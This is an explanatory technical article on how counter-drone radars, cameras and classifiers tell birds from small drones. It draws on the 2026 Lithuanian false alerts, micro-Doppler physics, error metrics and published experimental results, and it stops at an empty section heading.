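# Telling birds from drones, and what it shows about target discrimination by machines

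## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Counter-drone systems scan the sky around airports, military bases and borders for small unmanned aircraft, but most of what they detect is something else. Birds cause much of the confusion because they can be similar to small drones in size, speed and height. There are usually too many objects for people to check one by one, so software does most of the sorting. It can mistake a bird for a drone, which can close an airport, or let a drone through by classifying it as a bird.

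Lithuania had a harmless case of birds being mistaken for a drone on Sunday 13 September 2026. At 12:56 the authorities received indications of an unidentified object in the country's airspace, and three minutes later they warned people in Vilnius and three neighbouring districts to choose a place to shelter, according to the Lithuanian news report *Oro pavojus* (Lrytas, 2026). They also closed the capital's airport. NATO sent up at least one fighter from the Šiauliai air base, and its pilot saw that the contacts were a flock of birds. "On initial radar readings, marks left by birds and drones can be similar," the National Crisis Management Centre explained, as quoted in the Reuters report *Lithuania says drone sighting turns out to be flock of birds* (Sytas, 2026). The alert lasted 38 minutes, from 12:59 to 13:37, according to *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania*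 (Daily Baltic, 2026). Sytas reports that the airport reopened within those 38 minutes, but *Air alert in Vilnius lifted* (Xinhua, 2026) says it reopened at about 13:52, so flights may have been stopped for longer than the alert lasted. None of these reports mentions an automatic classifier, so the case is evidence of how similar radar echoes from birds and drones can be, but not a measured failure of any software.

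Officials had reasons not to wait for certainty. Before dawn on the same day, air force radars had tracked a possible drone heading towards the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, Lrytas also reported. In May, a drone had crashed in the Utena district without the military's systems detecting it, according to the public broadcaster LRT (*Defence minister presses Air Force on radar gaps*, 2026). Two days after the birds, an Italian NATO jet shot down a drone near Kaunas that the defence minister said carried an explosive (Sytas and Laizans, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*, 2026).

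Engineers use the term "confuser" for an object that looks like a drone to a sensor but isn't one. Birds are the most common example in the air, but there are many others. In June, a contact with drone-like characteristics set off an alert in Vilnius county and proved to be a stray balloon, according to LRT's *Vilnius yellow air alert lifted after radar contact identified as weather balloon* (2026). On 3 October, another alert affected 12 flights. Searchers found nothing, and the head of the crisis centre suggested an anomaly or a flock of birds, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania ends search for unidentified airborne object* (2026). Nobody identified the object, so the incident should not be counted as a case of birds mistaken for a drone.

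### Why a radar that detects small drones also detects birds

"Drone" covers everything from a toy to an aircraft the size of an airliner's little cousin, and the bird problem belongs to the light end. NATO sorts unmanned aircraft by their maximum take-off weight:

| Class | Maximum take-off weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I(a) | under 0.2 kg | Nano |
| I(b) | 0.2 to 2 kg | Micro |
| I(c) | 2 to 20 kg | Mini |
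| I(d) | 20 to 150 kg | Small |
| II | 150 to 600 kg | Tactical |
| III | over 600 kg | Medium or high altitude, long endurance |

The size labels can mislead, because a "small" drone in NATO's sense weighs at least 20 kg, while most people are more likely to use the term for a camera quadcopter such as the DJI Mavic 2, which weighs about 0.9 kg and falls in the micro class. In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023) cover all drones under 50 kg, which they call "miniature", and note that tactical and larger drones resemble ordinary aeroplanes on radar. This makes Vilnius a slightly awkward example, since the drones that stray into Baltic airspace are military ones and probably generally heavier than a hobbyist's quadcopter. But a flock can also look larger than a single bird, because the echoes of birds flying close together may reach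 the radar as one.

An object's radar cross section is how large it appears to a radar, given as an area or in decibels relative to one square metre. It depends on shape and material as well as physical size. Ahmad and colleagues report that the cross section of nano and micro drones may be far below 0.01 square metres, or −20 decibels. The power of the returning echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the radar cross section and R the distance. Suppose a radar can just detect an object with a cross section of one square metre at 20 km. An object of 0.01 square metres returns a hundredth of the power at the same distance, so the radar will first detect it at 20 divided by the fourth root of 100, or about 6.3 km. Detecting it at 20 km would require a radar a hundred times more sensitive, which would also pick up birds with a similar cross section. Large birds overlap in cross section with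 larger drones. kl.lt's *Gervės ar dronai?* ("Cranes or drones?") named migrating cranes, which have wingspans of more than two metres, as a possible source of confusion in the Lithuanian autumn.

Speed used to help radars separate targets from birds. Conventional radars suppress slow echoes to remove those from the ground, but this also largely removes a drone that is hovering or moving at less than 10 metres per second. If engineers lower the cut-off to keep the drone, they keep birds and cars as well. Slowness is still a useful clue when the expected threat is fast, though it would be of very little use against a quadcopter. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania cancels air alert after unidentified object disappears from radar* (2026) reports that during the October alert, the head of the crisis centre said the object was slower than a drone usually is.

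Height does not reliably distinguish birds from drones either. Small drones can fly 30 to 150 metres above the ground, where many kinds of birds may also be flying and where buildings and terrain interrupt the radar's view. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the values for drones and birds largely overlap on such measures, and that a classifier relying on them alone can perform rather poorly. Moving parts give a better clue, because rotor blades and wings shift the frequency of the echo in different ways.

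### Birds on radar before there were drones

Radar operators met this problem within a few years of having radar. In Britain during the Second World War, they saw pale wisps drifting across their screens with no aircraft to account for them, and called them angels, ghosts or phantoms. The ornithologist David Lack dated the earliest recorded detection of birds by radar to 1940. Observers confirmed by eye that gulls, herons and lapwings had caused some of the echoes. The more elusive angels went unexplained until the 1950s, when Ernst Sutter, working at Zurich airport, traced them to small songbirds. Ornithologists then began using radar to study migration, and still do.

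Birds remained a nuisance for air defence radar. In the 1950s Canada built the Mid-Canada Line, a chain of radar stations across the country in which a transmitter sent a continuous signal to a distant receiver and an aircraft passing between them disturbed it. Small objects, including birds, produced strong signals even at long distances, and the spring and autumn migrations swamped the system. American engineers who wanted a similar radar to fill gaps in the Distant Early Warning Line, farther north, first considered lower frequencies, but large Arctic birds reflected those too. They eventually designed the AN/FPS-23, which measured speed from the Doppler effect (the change in frequency that a moving object causes) and discarded anything slower than 125 miles per hour, about 56 metres per second. It went into operation in 1957. The filter removed most passing birds, but birds that gathered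 around the stations' warm diesel generators still overwhelmed it, and the light aircraft that served the stations set off alarms all along the line. The operators shut it down in 1963. The filter relied on enemy bombers being fast, so it would also discard a drone flying at 10 metres per second.

### From an echo to a declaration

A modern drone radar therefore keeps birds in its data and tries to separate them from drones afterwards. The process normally has three steps, detection, tracking and classification, followed by a decision. The example used here is a gull gliding at 12 metres per second, 80 metres up and two kilometres from a radar like Gamekeeper, a model from the defence company Thales that Ahmad and colleagues use for their examples. Gamekeeper continuously covers a quarter of the horizon, out to 7.5 km, and updates its picture about every 0.27 seconds.

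Detection means establishing that something is there, without identifying it. The gull's echo must stand out from the background. Engineers measure how much it does with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the wanted signal relative to the background, in decibels. If the echo is strong enough, the radar records a point with a distance, a direction, a height and a speed.

At the next update the gull has moved about three metres and produces another point. The tracking software predicts where the first object should be, finds the new point close to the prediction, and joins the two points. After several updates the joined points form a track, which is the path a sensor assembles from successive detections of one object. If the gull turns sharply, or its echo is lost among reflections from a hillside, the track may break, meaning that the software drops it and a few seconds later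 opens a new one, with a new number, for the same bird.

Classification assigns the tracked object to a category, such as drone or bird. The software uses the strength of the echo, the speed, the height, the curvature of the path and any trace of rotors. Older programs apply hand-written rules to these features. Newer ones are often neural networks that learn from labelled recordings. Good labels for birds take a lot of work to produce, because people must fit the birds with transmitters or follow them with cameras. The output is usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Our gull, gliding in a straight line, might score 0.62 for "drone".

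Ahmad and colleagues show how three classifiers scored a single quadcopter, half a metre across and roughly 1.5 to 2 km from the radar. All three did reasonably well at identifying it as a drone, but their scores rose and fell with the quality of the measurements. A real drone's score may be doubtful for several seconds, and a bird may score like a drone for a second.

The decision depends on the threshold, the confidence score above which the system declares a drone. The system would declare the gull a drone at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A declaration may turn a camera towards the object, alert an operator or eventually lead somebody to close the airspace. Waiting for a higher score leaves less time to respond. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a drone approaching an airport's landing path at 15 metres per second. Controllers have two minutes to warn aircraft if the drone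 is recognised at 1.8 km, and four minutes if it is recognised at 3.6 km.

### How to count the errors

As an invented example, suppose a radar tracks 10 drones and 90 birds, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5.

| | Declared a drone | Not declared a drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Birds | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real drones that the system declares to be drones, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-drones that it declares to be drones, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of drone declarations that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%, so an operator who responds to every declaration will be responding to a bird half the time. Accuracy is the share of all 100 objects that the system gets right. It is also 90%, so an operator couldn't tell from accuracy alone that half the drone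 declarations are wrong.

Suppose the operator now raises the threshold to 0.9, and the system declares seven of the drones and two of the birds to be drones. Precision rises to 7 of 9, or 78%, and the false positive rate drops to about 2%. Recall falls to 70%, which means the system misses three drones instead of one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence or a better classifier.

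Precision also depends on the base rate, the fraction of tracked objects that are drones. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). In the table, b is 0.1, which gives the precision of 50%. Drones are usually rarer than other objects around drone surveillance radars. If only one tracked object in a hundred were a drone, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 8%.

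A classifier's recall depends on whether it is calculated per radar update or per object. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a drone that a radar tracks for nine updates, in five of which the classifier calls it a drone. Recall is 5/9, or 56%, per update, but 100% per object, because the system declared the drone at least once. Counting per object makes performance on birds look worse, since a single wrong update can be enough to raise an alarm. Each such alarm adds to the false alarm rate, the number of non-drone tracks declared drones per hour, which is closer to what an operator experiences than any percentage.

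### A physical question and a legal one

In the law of armed conflict, the principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

The sorting described so far does not address that principle. A good enough sensor could in theory tell a bird from a drone by the echo alone. But whether a drone is a military objective depends on who is using it and for what, and a surveyor's quadcopter may return the same echo as an army's quadcopter of the same model. Even in peacetime, after pilots had shot down the drone near Kaunas and soldiers had filmed the debris, the Lithuanian defence minister told reporters that only an examination of the wreckage would show whose it was, according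 to Sytas and Laizans.

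## How radar tells a rotor from a wing

Radar cross section doesn't work for sorting drones from birds, although it would be the simplest method because every radar that detects an object also measures the strength of its echo. *Compact-Range RCS Measurements and Modeling of Small Drones* (Ezuma, Funderburk and Guvenc, 2019) reports measurements that show why. Each of three commercial drones was placed on a foam turntable in an echo-free chamber, and its echo was recorded every two degrees of rotation. The average cross sections at 15 GHz were between −15.0 and −14.2 decibels, or 0.031 to 0.038 square metres. At 25 GHz they were between −12.4 and −9.6 decibels, and the average for one drone, a Trimble ZX5, was three times as large as at 15 GHz.

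Much smaller drones return far less power. Balleri (2021), in *Measurements of the Radar Cross Section of a nano-drone at K-band*, used a similar setup at 24 GHz to measure a toy quadcopter a few centimetres across. Its cross section ranged from about −25 decibels at the most favourable angles to about −50 or lower at others, so the toy can return several hundred times as much power from one angle as from another.

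Rahman and Robertson (2019), in *In-flight RCS measurements of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, measured the radar cross sections of drones and birds with the same radars, at 24 GHz (K-band) and 94 GHz (W-band). They used three drones weighing 1.2 to 3.3 kg and four trained birds of prey, from a 0.26 kg northern hawk owl to a 1.84 kg tawny eagle. Cross section broadly increased with size and fluctuated significantly as each object turned and moved. To estimate the range of such radars, Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, used the same cross section, about −20 decibels, for a typical drone and a typical bird.

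A bird of −20 decibels has a larger cross section than Balleri's toy at any angle, but a smaller one than the average of any drone that Ezuma and colleagues measured. A cut-off at −20 decibels would therefore miss either the toy or the quadcopters, depending on which side was classed as drones. The comparison is rough, because averages from a chamber are not quite comparable with a rounded figure for objects in flight. But a single drone's cross section varies so much with angle that better figures would be unlikely to produce a usable cut-off.

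### The frequency shift from a spinning blade

An object moving towards a radar raises the frequency of the echo, and an object moving away lowers it. The shift is 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the object's speed along the line between it and the radar, and λ is the radar's wavelength. The factor of two is there because the motion changes the frequency once as the wave reaches the object and again as it returns.

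A drone and a bird flying at the same speed shift the frequency by the same amount. But both have parts that move relative to the body, and these parts add smaller or larger shifts of their own, which engineers call micro-Doppler. For a rotor, the largest shift follows from the speed of the blade tip. In each turn, the tip of a blade of length *L* travels once around a circle, a distance of 2π*L*. If the rotor turns Ω times a second:

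tip speed = 2π × Ω × *L*

largest shift = 2 × tip speed ÷ λ

The shift is largest when the blade is at right angles to the line of sight, because its tip is then moving straight towards or away from the radar. If the radar is below a level rotor, this maximum shift is multiplied by the cosine of the elevation angle.

A 12 cm blade turning 100 times a second has a tip speed of 2π × 100 × 0.12, or about 75 metres per second. A 10 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3 cm, so the largest Doppler shift is 2 × 75 ÷ 0.03, or about 5 kHz. Many long-range drone radars use L-band, between 1 and 2 GHz. At 1.3 GHz the wavelength is 23 cm, and the same blade produces a shift of only about 650 Hz.

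Wings are much slower. Rahman and Robertson recorded four to six wingbeats a second. The wings of their Harris's hawk moved at 2 to 6 metres per second relative to its body, and those of the tawny eagle at up to 12. The same formula gives these shifts:

| Moving part | Speed | 1.3 GHz | 10 GHz | 24 GHz | 94 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of a 12 cm blade, 100 turns a second | 75 m/s | 650 Hz | 5 kHz | 12 kHz | 47 kHz |
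| Wing of the tawny eagle | 12 m/s | 100 Hz | 800 Hz | 1.9 kHz | 7.5 kHz |
| Wing of the Harris's hawk | 6 m/s | 50 Hz | 400 Hz | 1 kHz | 3.8 kHz |
| Body of either, in level flight | 10 m/s | 90 Hz | 670 Hz | 1.6 kHz | 6.3 kHz |

The patterns differ in shape as well as width. The parts of a blade nearer the hub move more slowly than the tip, so a rotor's echo fills the whole band up to the largest shift. While one blade approaches the radar, the opposite one recedes, which fills a matching band on the other side of the body's frequency. A bird's wings go up and down together, so its pattern is lopsided, as Narayanan, Tsang and Bharadwaj (2023) point out in *Classification and Discrimination of Birds and Small Drones Using Radar Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Images*.

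Rotors and wings also differ in rhythm. A two-bladed rotor is broadside to the radar twice per turn, and each time it returns a brief flash. The rotor in the example would flash 200 times a second while the drone was in the air. The birds of prey flapped mostly when taking off and landing, and glided in between.

A hundred turns a second is a round figure, and real rotors vary. Rahman and Robertson (2019), in *Millimeter-wave radar micro-Doppler feature extraction of consumer drones and birds*, tethered a DJI Phantom 3 fitted with only one propeller and counted about 91 flashes a second, or about 45 turns. At that speed, the blade's shift would be less than half the figure in the table, but still about three times that of the eagle's wing.

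Rotor speed can reveal a drone's presence and also give clues about its load. A heavier load generally makes the rotors turn faster, and Ahmad and colleagues note that a sudden change in speed may mean the drone has dropped something. *Bistatic Micro-Doppler Analysis of a Vertical Takeoff and Landing (VTOL) Drone* (2025) reports that the propellers of a drone that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane produce distinct patterns, which software could use to tell whether it is hovering, cruising or switching between the two. The study examines only the drone and leaves building a classifier to later work.

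### Turning the echo into a picture

To show these shifts, software cuts the received signal into short windows and calculates how much power each window contains at each frequency. It then plots the results as a spectrogram, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A gliding bird appears as a single line, a flapping bird as a line with regular bulges, and a drone as a line with flashes or parallel stripes on both sides.

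The length of the window affects how well radar can separate a blade's flashes and measure its speed. Narayanan and colleagues simulated rotors turning 56 times a second, with the signal sampled 44,100 times a second. With two blades, such a rotor would flash about every 9 milliseconds. A window of 64 samples lasts 1.5 milliseconds, which is short enough to separate the flashes but too short to measure the blade's speed precisely. A window of 512 samples lasts 11.6 milliseconds, which measures the speed more precisely but blurs the flashes together. Narayanan and colleagues chose 128 samples for their experiments. When the window is much longer than the gap between flashes, a rotor appears as stripes whose spacing depends on the flash rate, although several rotors turning at different speeds make the spacing irregular.

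To measure a frequency shift correctly, the radar must also send at least two pulses per cycle, so a shift of 5 kHz requires 10,000 pulses a second. A Phantom's 13 cm blades at 100 turns a second would require about 26,000 at 24 GHz and 100,000 at 94 GHz. Rahman and Robertson considered such rates too demanding for the hardware, and used about 4,250 and 12,400 short frequency sweeps a second, which serve the same purpose as pulses here. These rates were enough to follow bodies moving at up to 13 and 10 metres per second.

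When the pulse rate is too low, a large Doppler shift shows up as a smaller, false one, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly backwards. The echoes from the blades then spread over the full height of the spectrogram. Software can no longer measure the rotor speed from it, but the spread is still a good sign of a drone, because none of the birds produced anything like it. The same error can affect a fast bird. The Indian eagle owl reached nearly 13 metres per second on its way to the perch, and its line on the 94 GHz spectrogram jumped to the opposite side, as though the owl were flying away.

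A long-range radar can't raise its pulse rate indefinitely, because it normally has to wait for one echo before it sends the next pulse. An echo from 10 km away takes 67 microseconds to return, which allows about 15,000 pulses a second. At L-band, the blade in the example needs only 1,300. *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) used an L-band radar at the University of Birmingham that reaches 10 km and sends 4,096 pulses in 280 milliseconds, or about 14,600 a second. For a radar like this, the difficulty is getting a strong enough echo from the blades.

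### How distance hides the blades

Blades are thin, and manufacturers often make them of plastic or carbon fibre, which reflect poorly. Ahmad and colleagues put the echo from the rotors 15 to 20 decibels below that of the body, which is between about a thirtieth and a hundredth of the power. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross section, so if the radar processes both echoes in the same way:

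range for the blades ÷ range for the body = 10^(−15/40) to 10^(−20/40) = 0.42 to 0.32

A radar that can detect a drone's body up to 5 km away would therefore detect its blades only within about 1.6 to 2.1 km. Beyond that, it can track the drone but not detect its rotor. The blades are detectable in only 10 to 18% of the area the radar covers.

The gap can be wider. Rahman and Robertson found the blades' echoes 20 to 40 decibels weaker than the body's, depending on the angle, which means a radar can detect the blades at only 10 to 32% of the body's detection range. They estimated that a low-power 24 GHz radar using a single measurement would detect a typical drone at about 700 metres, but its blades at only 70 to 220 metres.

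A radar can recover some of this distance by observing one object for longer. Ahmad and colleagues suggest radars that do this automatically when an object is hard to identify. But even in the ideal case, making up 15 decibels takes about thirty times as much observation time, and rotor speeds may not stay constant for that long. Other machines with rotors, such as roof fans, generators and air-conditioning units, can also produce micro-Doppler in a city.

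Wings return a much stronger echo relative to the body than blades do. Rahman and Robertson measured wing echoes at 0 to 10 decibels below the body's, so by the same arithmetic wings should remain detectable to at least 56% of the range at which the radar can detect the bird. But at L-band a wing shifts the echo's frequency by only 50 to 100 Hz, which is hard to separate from the movement of the body. At long range an L-band radar may therefore detect neither a drone's rotor nor a bird's wingbeat, so the absence of a rotor signal is poor evidence that the object is a bird.

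### Motion and flight pattern

When there is no micro-Doppler to use, software can still examine how the whole object moves. It can take speed, height, curvature, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) from the track and summarise each over time, for example as an average and a standard deviation. Tracking errors distort these measures. If the measured positions jump about, a drone flying straight will seem to swerve. Even with perfect tracking, birds and drones would still overlap in these measures.

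*Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars* (Tsakirakis, 2022), a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology with Thales, reports a more encouraging result. Two simple classifiers using measures such as average speed, changes of heading and curvature distinguished drones from birds with more than 95% accuracy. In a separate comparison of flights lasting 4 to 30 seconds, accuracy was above 98% at every length. However, the bird tracks came from GPS tags on real birds, while the drone tracks came from a flight simulator that sent a quadcopter between random points, so the classifiers may partly have learned to distinguish simulated tracks from GPS tracks.

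The thesis also used tracks from a real portable radar, but these had no labels. Tsakirakis therefore used software to group similar tracks, and compared the groups with some flights known to be drones. The software put 749 tracks in the bird group and 2,609 in the drone group. Nobody can say how many of those assignments were right, because most of the objects were unidentified.

The width of the body's line on a spectrogram can also help tell a bird from a drone. White and colleagues tested this on two small quadcopters, the 249-gram DJI Mini 2 and the 895-gram DJI Mavic 3, whose rotors did not show up on the Birmingham radar. At each update, they found the strongest frequency outside the ground clutter and measured how far the signal extended on either side before it fell towards the noise. The birds' lines were wider and varied more. A simple classifier using this width was right 83%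 of the time when only one object was in the beam. When several objects shared the beam, performance dropped by up to about 18%, and some of the measures did little better than chance. The radar's beams are broad, so birds often appeared in the drones' recordings.

Over a longer period, the shape of the route may distinguish a drone from a bird. Flight-planning software tends to send drones along straight legs between waypoints or around racetrack-shaped or hexagonal loops, whereas birds seldom fly like that and are more likely to swoop. But the radar has to follow the object long enough for a shape to emerge, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second takes half a minute to cover 450 metres. Tracks of small objects also tend to break at long range. A person flying a drone by hand may follow no regular route, so this clue works best against operators who don't try to avoid regular patterns.

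Ahmad and colleagues recommend combining micro-Doppler, motion and flight pattern where available. This makes sense because the three fail under different conditions. A drone two kilometres away may show no rotor signal but fly in a straight line. One hovering close by has a clear rotor signal but almost no motion to measure.

### How the classifiers use the evidence

Support vector machines work on a short list of numbers. Rahman and Robertson reduced each spectrogram from their 94 GHz recordings to four: how widely the micro-Doppler spreads, how much of the picture it fills, how strong it is and how regularly it repeats. They measured the spread by shifting the body's line to the centre and counting the frequencies at which the signal was above a set level at least half the time. The count was 512, every frequency in the spectrogram, for a DJI Inspire 1 and 86 for the northern hawk owl.

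Each spectrogram then becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the drones from the birds with the widest gap on either side, and classifies each new recording by which side it falls on. The method needs little computing power, but it can use only the measurements its designers chose.

A decision tree classifies a target by applying a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples. It might first check for power far from the body's frequency and, if there is none, check the curvature of the path. The tree that Ahmad and colleagues tested combines rotor signals with motion, so it can still classify a target when the blades are out of range. It scores the target at every radar update, and the software averages recent scores to smooth them.

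Convolutional neural networks take the spectrogram itself as input. They slide small filters, often three or five pixels wide, across it to pick out edges and lines. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Nobody has to decide beforehand which measurements matter, but the network needs many more examples and can learn accidental features of the recordings.

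Rahman and Robertson compared two networks in *Classification of drones and birds using convolutional neural networks*. The first, GoogLeNet, had already learned to recognise general shapes from about 1.2 million images. They kept its first ten layers unchanged and retrained the rest on spectrograms. They built the second themselves, with 34 layers, and gave it greyscale spectrograms because a spectrogram's colours are arbitrary. GoogLeNet was more accurate but took 0.4 seconds per picture, against 0.05 for the smaller network. This difference matters when a radar is following several hundred objects, because GoogLeNet would need two minutes on that computer to classify 300 pictures one after another.

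A network may also need several seconds of radar data before it can classify a target. One that Ahmad and colleagues tested uses spectrograms 5.5 seconds long, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 80 metres in that time. Another uses a single update, so it classifies the target sooner but from less data.

### What the experiments found

The table gives the main results. They are not directly comparable, because the studies used different radars, distances and test data.

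| Study and method | Radar | Drones and birds | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, support vector machine | 10 GHz | 3 drones, 4 caged birds | 238 spectrograms | 96% accuracy |
| Rahman and Robertson, support vector machine and linear discriminant | 94 GHz | 3 drones, 4 trained birds | 28 spectrograms | 100% accuracy |
| Rahman and Robertson, neural networks | 24 and 94 GHz | The same 3 drones and 4 birds | 556 spectrograms from a drone's flight, 746 from a hawk's | 94 to 99% on the drone's, 98 to 100% on the hawk's |
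| White and colleagues, neural network | L-band | 2 small drones, wild birds | 957 spectrograms | 89% accuracy |
| Ahmad and colleagues, decision tree | L-band | At least 7 drone types, all other tracked objects | 25 recordings, about 4 hours | 97% accuracy, 83% recall |

The highest scores come from the shortest distances. In the 10 GHz study, the drones were 3 to 15 metres from the radar. Even at that range, their blades reflected so little that Narayanan and colleagues stuck reflective tape on the tips. The birds were two eagles, a hawk and a kestrel, flying between perches in an enclosure at a Pennsylvania sanctuary where most of the birds have disabilities. The 96% score shows that the two patterns are easy to tell apart when both are clear, but it gives little indication of how well radar would identify a drone a kilometre away. Rahman and Robertson used ordinary blades, but they recorded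 their training data at 30 to 120 metres.

The choice of pictures also makes some of the tests easier. Narayanan and colleagues kept only spectrograms in which micro-Doppler was present. White and colleagues had no independent record of what the wild birds were, so they labelled the tracks by eye and kept only the unambiguous ones. Nearly all their drones flew within 2 km, while the birds were spread over the radar's whole field of view, and a network could have used that difference to tell them apart. Still, 89% is a respectable result for drones whose rotors the radar could not detect.

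The 100% result comes from 28 spectrograms, four for each of the three drones and four birds. Even if these were independent trials, a classifier that is wrong one time in ten would get all 28 right about 5% of the time. They were not really independent, because the classifier was trained and tested on recordings of the same few drones and birds.

Rahman and Robertson used far more pictures for their neural networks, but they tested them on flights by a DJI Inspire 1 and a Harris's hawk, both of which also appear in the training data. The hawk was outside the beam for much of its flight, so many of the pictures classified correctly from its recording had no bird in them. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on 324 pictures that contained at least part of a bird's signal. Their own network misclassified four of these (1.2%) as drones, and GoogLeNet misclassified none. On 204 pictures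 from a different 94 GHz radar, the networks were 95 to 99% accurate. This is useful evidence that they had not just learned the quirks of one instrument, but that radar had recorded only a drone, so the test could not show whether the networks would mistake birds for drones.

*AirGuard* (Luo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using mobile phone base stations at 26 GHz as radars. It reports an average accuracy of 99.37%, which looks better than most of these results but comes from simulation only. The researchers made computer models of six types of drone and nine types of bird, calculated 3,600 echoes from them, and added random noise to each echo 66 times to produce 237,600 samples. The training and test samples came from this pool. If the researchers split it at random, almost every test sample had a copy in the training data that differed only in its noise.

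The simulation is more informative about which evidence helps. Besides micro-Doppler, the AirGuard network uses a range profile, which shows how the echo is spread along the length of the object. The network mistook 38% of the owl samples for drones when it used the range profile alone, and about 1% when it used both. Real birds may behave less regularly than the simulated ones, whose flapping follows an equation.

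The trials that Ahmad and colleagues describe come closest to ordinary use. Several of the researchers work for Thales, but the classifier was experimental, not the one in the company's product. The drones ranged from a DJI Mavic 2 to a 10 kg Alta X and included a fixed-wing model. They flew up to 7.5 km from the radar, with more than half the flights beyond 3 km, while the radar also tracked everything else in the area. On average, the classifier recognised the drone in 83% of the updates in which the radar was tracking it. That share fell substantially as the signal-to-noise ratio declined.

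## What cameras, microphones and radio receivers add

When a drone's rotor echo is too weak for radar to use, a counter-drone system can look for the drone's outline, its sound or its radio signals instead. These cues have largely unrelated physical causes, which makes them useful as checks on radar. Their detection ranges also differ widely.

### How many pixels a drone covers

A camera can show wings or rotor arms directly, provided the object covers enough pixels. That number depends on the lens:

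pixels across the drone = picture width in pixels × drone width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the lens's angle))

A 4K camera produces a picture 3,840 pixels wide. With a telephoto lens that covers 3 degrees, the picture spans 26 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a drone 35 cm wide covers 51 pixels. At 2 km it covers 13. With a lens that covers 30 degrees, the same drone is 5 pixels wide at 500 metres and about one pixel wide at 2 km, but the camera can cover the whole horizon in 12 pictures instead of 120.

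Software often discards part of this detail. In *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025) used a detector that shrinks every picture to 640 pixels wide, which makes a drone in a 4K picture one-sixth as wide. They therefore also cut each picture into four overlapping segments, each 55% as wide and high as the original, and ran the detector on those as well. The table shows the effect on the 35 cm drone.

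| Lens and distance | Pixels as recorded | Whole picture shrunk | Segment shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees, 500 m | 51 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 degrees, 2 km | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 degrees, 500 m | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 30 degrees, 2 km | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Researchers who study small targets often define them as smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. By that definition, the drone is small at 2 km, even in the full-size image from the telephoto lens.

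A single picture also doesn't show how far away an object is. A 35 cm drone at 500 metres has the same apparent width as a bird with a 70 cm wingspan at 1 km, or an insect 7 mm across at 10 metres. Laroca and colleagues describe a system by Svanström and colleagues that combined visible cameras, infrared cameras and microphones. They report that the cameras' false positives came mainly from insects and clouds.

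### Detectors that work frame by frame

Most camera systems use a neural network that searches one video frame at a time. The most common family is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". The network divides the frame into a grid and, for each cell, estimates the position and size of a box around any object there and gives the box a score for each category. The software drops boxes with low scores and, where several overlap on one object, keeps only the highest-scoring one.

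Laroca and colleagues trained a YOLO network to recognise both drones and birds, then ignored any birds it detected. A network trained on drones alone did slightly worse, presumably because it had never had to learn to tell birds from drones. They also tried passing each detected drone to another classifier. This removed many false positives, but also so many real drones that overall performance fell. The second classifier used the same few pixels as the first, so it had no new evidence.

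*SimD3* (2026) reports that later versions of the YOLO network bring no consistent improvement when a drone covers only a few pixels, and that YOLOv5, from 2020, remained highly competitive with versions up to 12. *Drone recognition using deep learning methods* (2026) compared several image classifiers and found that their main error was labelling a bird as a drone. The test allowed only the answers "bird" and "drone", so it can't show how the classifiers would treat a balloon or an airliner.

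### Why motion across frames helps

A bird and a drone that look identical in one frame may look different over a second. If a bird flaps five times a second and the camera records 30 frames a second, the bird's outline widens and narrows once every six frames. A quadcopter's outline hardly changes unless it turns.

In *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification*, Akyon, Akagunduz and colleagues (2022) argue that distant birds are difficult to tell from drones without information from a sequence of pictures. They cite a method that achieved the best results in a 2021 competition by detecting drones in single frames and linking the detections into tracks, but failed in most scenarios to distinguish the tracks of distant birds from those of drones. They added a network that classifies a short sequence of pictures cut from each track. The same group's later system, which won the 2023 competition,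 used eight pictures per track. If the detector lost the object, the software searched near the object's last position for a patch that looked the same.

The software must first link the right boxes, which is harder for birds than for most objects. MVA's *Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds (SMOT4SB) Challenge 2025*, a contest in tracking birds filmed from drones, describes birds as often covering only a few pixels and moving rapidly and irregularly. A moving camera adds its own motion to the bird's. One remedy is to shift successive pictures to keep the object in the centre, then classify the whole stack. Rozantsev and colleagues did this and reported an average precision above 0.84 for drones, according to *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (Wang, Berg and colleagues, 2025).

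Laroca and colleagues used neighbouring frames only to fill gaps. If the detector missed a drone in one frame but found one shortly before and shortly after, the software added a box to that frame with half the average confidence. This recovers missed drones but adds a few false positives, and it doesn't check whether the object flaps its wings.

### The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge

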